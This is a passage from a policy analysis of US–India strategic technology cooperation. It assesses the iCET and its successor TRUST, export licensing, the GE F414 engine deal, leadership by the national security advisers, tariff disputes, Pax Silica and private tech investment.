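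These numbers cover only exports under the Commerce Department's rules, so they are of almost no use for judging exports of fighter engines, missiles or armoured vehicles, which need State Department approval. The low refusal rate also leaves out companies that never applied, and Bhandari thinks it plausible that high-tech trade is small because many exporters expect a refusal. The data come from the year before the iCET's first formal meeting, so they cannot show whether the initiative made licensing faster or easier. They also predate the changes on missile-related exports and Indian nuclear bodies that Sullivan announced in January 2025.

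After the civil nuclear agreement of 2005, Washington greatly relaxed its export controls on India. The share of American exports to India that needed a licence fell from 25 per cent in 1999 to 0.1 per cent in 2008, and the average time to process an application from 52 days in 2003 to 33 in 2007, similar to the times for Israel, France and the United Kingdom. If Commerce Department licences had been the main obstacle, the following decade should have produced many joint projects, but it produced few, even under the DTTI.

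The low use of STA-1 probably reflects confusion about the rules. Bhandari says many companies do not know which rules apply to them, and the rules keep changing. The two governments agreed in March 2023 to set up the Strategic Trade Dialogue and launched it that June. It held workshops in Bengaluru, New Delhi and other cities to explain American controls to companies and universities. Bhandari wanted it to cover upcoming rule changes as well, because one American proposal would have removed drone software from what India could receive under the exception. Such workshops can help only companies that want to trade and are unsure how, so they would not have persuaded GE to give up its turbine designs.

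Licensing was probably not the main obstacle to the F414 deal. Washington cleared the deal in about ten weeks, while the bargaining over know-how and money has taken more than three years. Licensing and bargaining are hard to separate completely, since both governments were still reviewing the technical talks in 2025 and GE can share only what its licence allows. But GE would have good reasons to guard its most valuable designs even without ITAR. A waiver would have helped smaller companies more.

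### Obstacles in India

Some of the delay comes from India. Its purchases of American weapons have taken longer as they have become more complex. According to The Wire, transport aircraft took about two years to get from requirement to contract, but howitzers took nearly nine and the Seahawks more than ten. American approvals account for part of that time and Indian procurement for the rest. In June 2026, HAL was still struggling to make an Israeli radar work on the Tejas Mark 1A, and the defence ministry was considering fining it for late deliveries.

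The Indian government has started to look beyond HAL for new aircraft. In November 2026 it had three bids to build the AMCA prototypes (Singsit 2026, *Three bids in as India near selection of AMCA stealth fighter partner*), all led by private companies. That may improve how India builds aircraft, but HAL remains GE's partner for the F414, so that state-owned company alone still has to absorb whatever technology GE agrees to transfer.

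Rajeev is more worried about research. He cites India's official Economic Survey for 2025–26, which puts research and development spending at 0.64 per cent of GDP, against 3.48 per cent in the United States and 2.43 per cent in China. Indian companies provide only 41 per cent of that money, while companies in the other two countries provide about three-quarters. He also criticises doctoral programmes that treat students as labour, and notes that few of India's many patent applications succeed. He argues that American companies gain little from developing weapons with partners who have little technology to offer.

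Rajeev acknowledges that the figures cover the whole economy because exact ones for defence are not available. Weak research makes it hard for India to design an engine jointly with GE, but it matters less for building one from GE's drawings, which is most of what the F414 plan involves. HAL has produced foreign aircraft under licence since the 1960s.

Most of those aircraft were Russian, and the company that would make F414s also built MiG and Sukhoi fighters. Russia supplied about 36 per cent of India's major arms imports in 2020–24, against about 13 per cent from the United States. American officials have to consider whether sensitive designs would be safe in a company with such long ties to Russian industry. They knew about the Russian connection when they cleared the F414 in 2023, so it did not stop the deal, but it probably made them cautious about how much technology GE could hand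 over.

### Is India still only a buyer?

The Wire criticizes the United States most harshly. It argues that Russia, France and Israel have been more willing to share technology, and that ITAR export controls and companies that guard their know-how repeatedly obstruct American promises. Russia helped India develop the BrahMos cruise missile and its nuclear submarines. France transferred the technology to build six submarines in Mumbai, and under plans for 114 more Rafale fighters, India would build 96 of them.

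The comparison is fair for whole weapons but less so for engines. In BrahMos, Russia supplied the propulsion and India the guidance. France still withholds the source code for the Rafale's main systems. The Wire acknowledges that every major aerospace power protects its engine technology, so GE's refusal to share the core of the F414 is normal for the industry. Much of The Wire's other evidence comes from unnamed Indian officials and executives, some of whom have reason to be frustrated after years of negotiating with American suppliers.

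People who see progress can point to the export-control workshops, the contacts made through INDUS-X and, most impressively, the quick clearance of the F414. Washington agreed to let an Indian company make a modern American fighter engine only four years after the DTTI's work on engines had stopped. But both governments said they wanted to move beyond buying and selling, and by that standard the critics are right so far. The big contracts India has signed since the iCET began are for drones and F404 engines made by American companies. An F414 contract would change that, even if HAL still had to buy the parts that are hardest to make from GE.

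## Whether leadership by the national security advisers gave lasting results

### The case for running it from the top

Most of the large deals in the iCET's factsheets needed several parts of government to agree. The F414 engine needed approval from the State Department, the Pentagon and Congress, and Micron's plant involved India's electronics ministry, its tax authorities and the state of Gujarat. Each of these bodies protects its own rules. Their officials have good reason to be cautious, because they rarely suffer for refusing a licence but may suffer for approving a sale if the technology later leaks to a rival. One ministry also cannot overrule another. Supporters of the NSA-led model conclude that only an office close to the president or prime minister can force a decision.

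Chaudhuri and Bhandari offer the most evidence that the advisers' leadership produced results. In early 2023 the officials who ran American export controls were concentrating on China and Russia, and had little reason to spend time on Indian start-ups. The National Security Council pushed them to do more in India, and they were soon holding workshops there. Some Indian entrepreneurs then got licences in three to four months instead of the usual year or more. The council also steered the F414 jet engine deal through the Pentagon, an effort that one negotiator said "broke a lot of eggs".

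Leaders' meetings gave officials deadlines. In April 2023, INDUS-X was still an idea that a small group of officials and experts were discussing in Delhi. Modi was due in Washington in June, so they held weekly calls and launched it the day before he travelled. Factsheets, whose contents one negotiator called "hard-won words", also put pressure on officials because anything in them became government policy.

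Much of this rests on unnamed officials or on the authors' own involvement, but Chaudhuri and Bhandari claim only that leadership by the two security councils "likely" helped to clear bottlenecks. They give licensing figures without the number of cases or a comparison with other countries. Commerce Department licences for India already took only about a month in 2007, so the "record" of three to four months probably refers to military licences or includes the time companies spent on paperwork.

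The drone purchase is better documented publicly. In late 2023 the sale became entangled in an allegation that someone in India's security forces had approved an assassination plot on American soil. Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, let the sale go ahead in February 2024 after what he called "months of painstaking discussions with the Biden administration". The White House had clearly worked for it. But of the three reasons Chaudhuri and Bhandari give for the deal getting through, they consider the most important to be the role of the State Department and India's Ministry of External Affairs, which had much deeper contacts. Their best-documented case is therefore evidence for the foreign ministries' role at least as much as for the security advisers'.

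They also point out that other countries want the same arrangement. Britain and India announced one in July 2024, led by their own national security advisers, and at least three more governments had approached India. This is good evidence that the model appeals to diplomats but weak evidence that it produces results, because when Britain adopted it, eighteen months after the iCET's first formal meeting, India had not yet signed a contract for either the drones or the F414.

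The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 is the clearest case of leadership by the national security advisers failing. In *100 Days of TRUST and Trump*, Chaudhuri writes that India's supporters inside the Biden White House lost the argument over the rule to people whose main concern was China. He says Indians had thought of the iCET as a "business class corridor", and the rule put them at the back of the plane. An office close to the president can overrule a cautious ministry, but can do little when its aims conflict with the president's own priorities.

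### The cost of depending on a few people

Chaudhuri and Bhandari acknowledge that the iCET was "personality driven". It had no permanent secretariat, which let committed officials move quickly and try unconventional solutions. The lack of a secretariat also meant that the initiative could lose momentum when those officials left, because neither bureaucracy reliably rewards officials for such work. In October 2024, Chaudhuri and Bhandari expected some of the American team to stay if Kamala Harris won the presidential election and all of it to leave if Donald Trump won.

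National security advisers are also busy, and a war or a hostage crisis will usually take priority over reviewing biotechnology workshops. Sullivan and Doval's second meeting was delayed until the following year, and their third came so late that Sullivan's team had almost no time to act on what the two men had agreed.

The agenda still kept growing. By 2024, people involved in the initiative were talking about "iCET fatigue". Chaudhuri and Bhandari reported doubts in both countries about whether the governments had the capacity to deliver everything in the June 2023 joint statement, and warned that the iCET should not become "a bucket for all that is possible".

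In 2025 Chaudhuri judged that the iCET had done better in semiconductors, defence, space and export-control talks than in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. An overloaded agenda may explain some of the difference, but the advisers' offices were also better at moving stalled deals forward than at creating programmes. The stronger sectors had companies with investments to make or space agencies with missions already under way, while in the weaker ones the advisers had to start almost from nothing.

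### Carnegie India's three remedies

Chaudhuri and Bhandari considered three ways to make the initiative less fragile. The mildest was to give the State Department and the Ministry of External Affairs a formal role alongside the security advisers. Both were already doing much of the work, and both have staff who remain when an administration changes. They thought the advisers' offices had "incubated" the iCET but that it now needed the two ministries.

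A second option was to copy the European Union's Trade and Technology Councils with the United States and with India, which ministers lead jointly. On the Indian side, the ministries for external affairs, electronics and commerce would run the iCET together with the National Security Council Secretariat. More ministries would then have a stake in its success, but people pushing for change might have to win over every ministry involved, which is the problem that leadership by the national security advisers was meant to solve.

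Their "most radical" idea was to treat the iCET as a three-year incubator that had largely served its purpose, and to build something new on the contacts it had created. That would have ended the initiative early, since by January 2025 only two years had passed since the first formal meeting and several of the main projects were unfinished.

Carnegie India had earlier called for a more formal structure for iCET, but its late 2024 paper warned that "overengineering" would destroy the nimbleness that had produced results. It gave equal weight to the risk that a loose structure would leave iCET to officials who cared less about it, and did not recommend one structure over the others.

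Yet the Strategic Trade Dialogue, which they call "one of the most consequential outcomes of the iCET process", is a conventional body run by ministries. They rate it highly partly because the Commerce Department and the Ministry of External Affairs run it. Companies keep asking similar questions about export licences, so the work needs specialists who know the regulations and stay in their jobs from year to year. The ministries have divisions for this, unlike a national security adviser's office. The dialogue was also senior enough to matter, as India's foreign secretary led the delegation at its first meeting.

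The two views are compatible. A security adviser can usefully settle a single disputed decision, such as whether to clear an engine for export, while a ministry is better at work that has to continue for years. By that reasoning, ministries and agencies should have taken over much of the work listed in the factsheets, such as research grants, training schemes and workshops, as soon as the leaders had approved it.

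A later proposal applies the same idea to one field. In February 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and ORF America published a plan for US–India cooperation on AI and emerging technology. According to ORF America's *U.S.-India AI Cooperation Hinges on Standards and Infrastructure*, the plan calls for a standing AI Standards Council to align the two countries' technical standards. A council with one task would be easier to staff and judge than a framework covering fields as different as jet engines and medicines.

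### Who runs TRUST

Carnegie India (2025) described TRUST as "essentially a rebranded iCET", and the change of name did little damage by itself. Before the election, Chaudhuri and Bhandari had written for Carnegie India that Trump might rebrand or redesign the initiative and that this did not look like "a dealbreaker". The Trump administration also copied INDUS-X, one of the iCET's better-organised parts. INDUS Innovation, announced with TRUST, extends the INDUS-X approach from defence to space, energy and other technologies. Officials on both sides told Chaudhuri that the technology section of the February 2025 joint statement had been among the easier parts to negotiate.

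In the spring of 2025 Chaudhuri could find no public confirmation that the national security advisers would run TRUST, and he heard talk of handing it to their deputies. He thought this "would be a mistake", because the advisers' involvement shows a divided bureaucracy that the two countries' leaders want results. He urged the advisers to meet soon and formally launch the initiative, but the American adviser had already cancelled a trip to India planned for April. In late May it was India's deputy national security adviser, Pavan Kapoor, and its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, who discussed TRUST with companies in Washington, at a meeting hosted by the business group USISPF (2025).

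The old model survived on paper. The Tribune's *US State Secy Rubio meets NSA Doval, discusses defence, security* says the two national security advisers jointly oversee TRUST. It reports that Doval met Marco Rubio, who was both national security adviser and secretary of state, in New Delhi on 24 May 2026. India's foreign ministry listed TRUST among the subjects discussed. The American embassy's post about the meeting mentioned counterterrorism, regional stability and the Indo-Pacific, but not technology.

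The two advisers have discussed TRUST in person, as one item in a general conversation fifteen months after Trump and Modi announced it. Each of Sullivan and Doval's three meetings on the iCET produced a public list of commitments, but the Tribune mentions no such list from the 2026 meeting. In October, Hindustan Times' *Ahead of Marco Rubio’s India visit, US National Security Council* (2026) reported that a team from the council was likely to travel to India "to revive tech ties", which suggests that those ties had lost momentum.

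Rubio's two jobs also put Carnegie India's first remedy partly into practice, since he now led both the National Security Council and the State Department. Foreign ministry officials also took up TRUST. Misri discussed it with the State Department's Allison Hooker in September 2026, according to IANS's *India, US discuss energy security, SRIA and civil nuclear cooperation* (2026), but it was on a long list of subjects that began with energy and sanctions. Carnegie India had wanted the foreign ministries to add staff and continuity to the advisers' authority. But combining the two top American posts adds no staff, and it leaves one person with even less time for technology.

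### The missing AI roadmap

The February 2025 statement gave TRUST deadlines, which the iCET had mostly lacked. Chaudhuri counted five uses of "this year" in the statement. The most important technology deadline was for a roadmap on American-built AI infrastructure in India, which the two governments called a "central pillar" of TRUST. The roadmap was meant to open the Indian market to American suppliers, remove obstacles to financing and powering data centres, and support new AI models and applications. Officials hoped to have it ready for a visit by Trump in the last quarter of 2025.

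Carnegie India gathered officials and companies in April 2025 to discuss what should go into it. The companies' main problems included unreliable electricity, limits on the use of green power and a shortage of transformers. Indian developers wanted a promise that American export controls would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The two governments could address these practical matters in a short document.

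The year ended without a roadmap. On 18 February 2026, New Kerala's *US AI Advisor Urges India to Leverage American Innovation for Citizen Tools* still described it as a goal. Jaishankar and Bean, writing after the 2026 dispute over access to Anthropic's models, described it as something the two leaders had committed to develop. Neither government appears to have published it by early December 2026.

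Other evidence on TRUST is scarce. IMPRI, a think tank in New Delhi, found no public dashboard, budget or official review, and considered it too early to measure the initiative's effects. For the iCET, analysts could at least compare the factsheets with what happened. TRUST's experience suggests that setting dates, as ORF had asked, achieves little unless someone senior keeps asking about them.

### Tariffs and the trade deal

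Chaudhuri and Bhandari predicted in October 2024 that Trump's tariffs might cause trouble in the short term but were "unlikely to have a long-term effect on strategic technology cooperation". They also wrote that India's purchases of Russian oil were "hardly a matter of disagreement" any more. The purchases were in dispute again by August 2025, when Trump raised tariffs on Indian exports to 50 per cent, half of which was a punishment for buying Russian oil.

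The United States and India quarreled over Pakistan as well as trade. After India and Pakistan fought a brief conflict in May 2025, Trump took credit for the ceasefire, though Indian officials said Pakistan's commanders had requested it. He then received Pakistan's army chief at the White House. Curtis and colleagues at CNAS call this a breach of trust that will take time to repair, and they expect relations to remain weaker than they were under Biden and in Trump's first term.

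On 6 February 2026, the two governments announced a framework for an interim trade deal, which cut the tariff to 18 per cent in return for India's promise to buy more American goods. Negotiators were still working on the details in April, according to News On AIR's *Indian Ambassador to the US Vinay Mohan Kwatra Meets Top US Officials* (2026). In June, Modi and Trump told them to reach an agreement as soon as possible, according to The Hitavada's *US-India ties vital for globalsecurity* (2026). In October, IANS's *Rubio to hold talks with EAM Jaishankar, honour 26/11 victims* (2026) reported American hints that the "long-awaited" deal was close.

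Russia remained a problem too. By September 2026 the United States had a new law, the Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, and Rubio was discussing possible sanctions on countries that trade with either state. Chaudhuri and Bhandari had seen the iCET as a good place to explain American sanctions to Indian companies and banks. Explaining the rules may keep a company from breaking them by accident, but it doesn't help when Washington objects to Indian government policy.

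Despite all this, Curtis and colleagues conclude that economic, defence and technology ties "have been sustained". Some good evidence supports them. The two defence ministers renewed a ten-year defence agreement in October 2025, when the 50 per cent tariff was in force, and HAL ordered its 113 F404 engines from GE the following month. But according to the same CNAS report, the tariffs halted negotiations over six P-8I maritime patrol aircraft in August 2025, and India confirmed the purchase only after the trade deal. The delay of about six months fits the prediction of short-term trouble, but it also shows that the tariffs affected more than trade.

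Chaudhuri had anticipated this by the spring of 2025. He reported that the February joint statement depended largely on a trade agreement, and that the White House was treating trade and India's nuclear liability law as tests of the whole relationship. Insiders told him that some projects could proceed in parallel but that these two issues would "ultimately shade all else". Over the next year, this assessment proved much more accurate than the earlier prediction that tariffs and technology could be kept separate. India has since passed a nuclear energy law, and Curtis and colleagues want Washington to use it to expand civil nuclear cooperation.

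### Pax Silica

Two weeks after the trade framework, on 20 February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to strengthen supply chains for semiconductors and critical minerals. It also signed a joint statement with the United States on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". The timing fits Chaudhuri's account that trade was delaying everything else, although an AI summit in New Delhi that week also gave the governments an obvious occasion for these steps.

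The national security advisers did not sign either document. According to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*, the signatories were the top civil servant in India's electronics and IT ministry, the American ambassador and Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs. Ministries can therefore reach technology agreements without the advisers leading, at least when the agreement is a declaration. Pax Silica has not yet shown whether they can also force through a difficult licence or a transfer of engine technology. In June Helberg was still saying that India had "the potential to be a comprehensive partner" in the scheme (IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026)). Two days later IANS's *India-Us deepen AI, chip partnership* (2026) quoted officials as saying that the two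 countries were moving from policy frameworks to concrete projects.

American trade officials also planned to raise AI, data security and intellectual property with India in November 2026, in talks that an Indian official described as separate from the formal trade negotiations (Business Standard's *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (2026)). The two governments now discuss AI under TRUST, through Pax Silica and its AI partnership, and through their trade teams. An Indian company with a complaint about American chip exports might reasonably be unsure which channel to use, whereas the iCET was supposed to give such problems a single route to top officials.

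### What companies kept going by themselves

Much of the evidence that technology ties survived 2025 is private investment. Curtis and colleagues say that American companies account for most of the roughly $80 billion in technology investment in India. Jaishankar and Bean write that technology cooperation "continues to advance" despite the quarrels, citing investments such as Microsoft's $17.5 billion over four years for cloud and AI infrastructure.

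The tariffs posed little risk to these projects because they apply to goods that India exports to the United States, and a data centre in Visakhapatnam does not export goods. The companies came for Indian tax breaks, power and customers, so they would probably have kept investing even if TRUST had never existed.

The joint space missions of summer 2025 depended on governments, but both were well advanced before TRUST began and required no new decision from the security advisers. However, the two governments needed to reach a new agreement to produce the AI roadmap, and companies could not write it for them.
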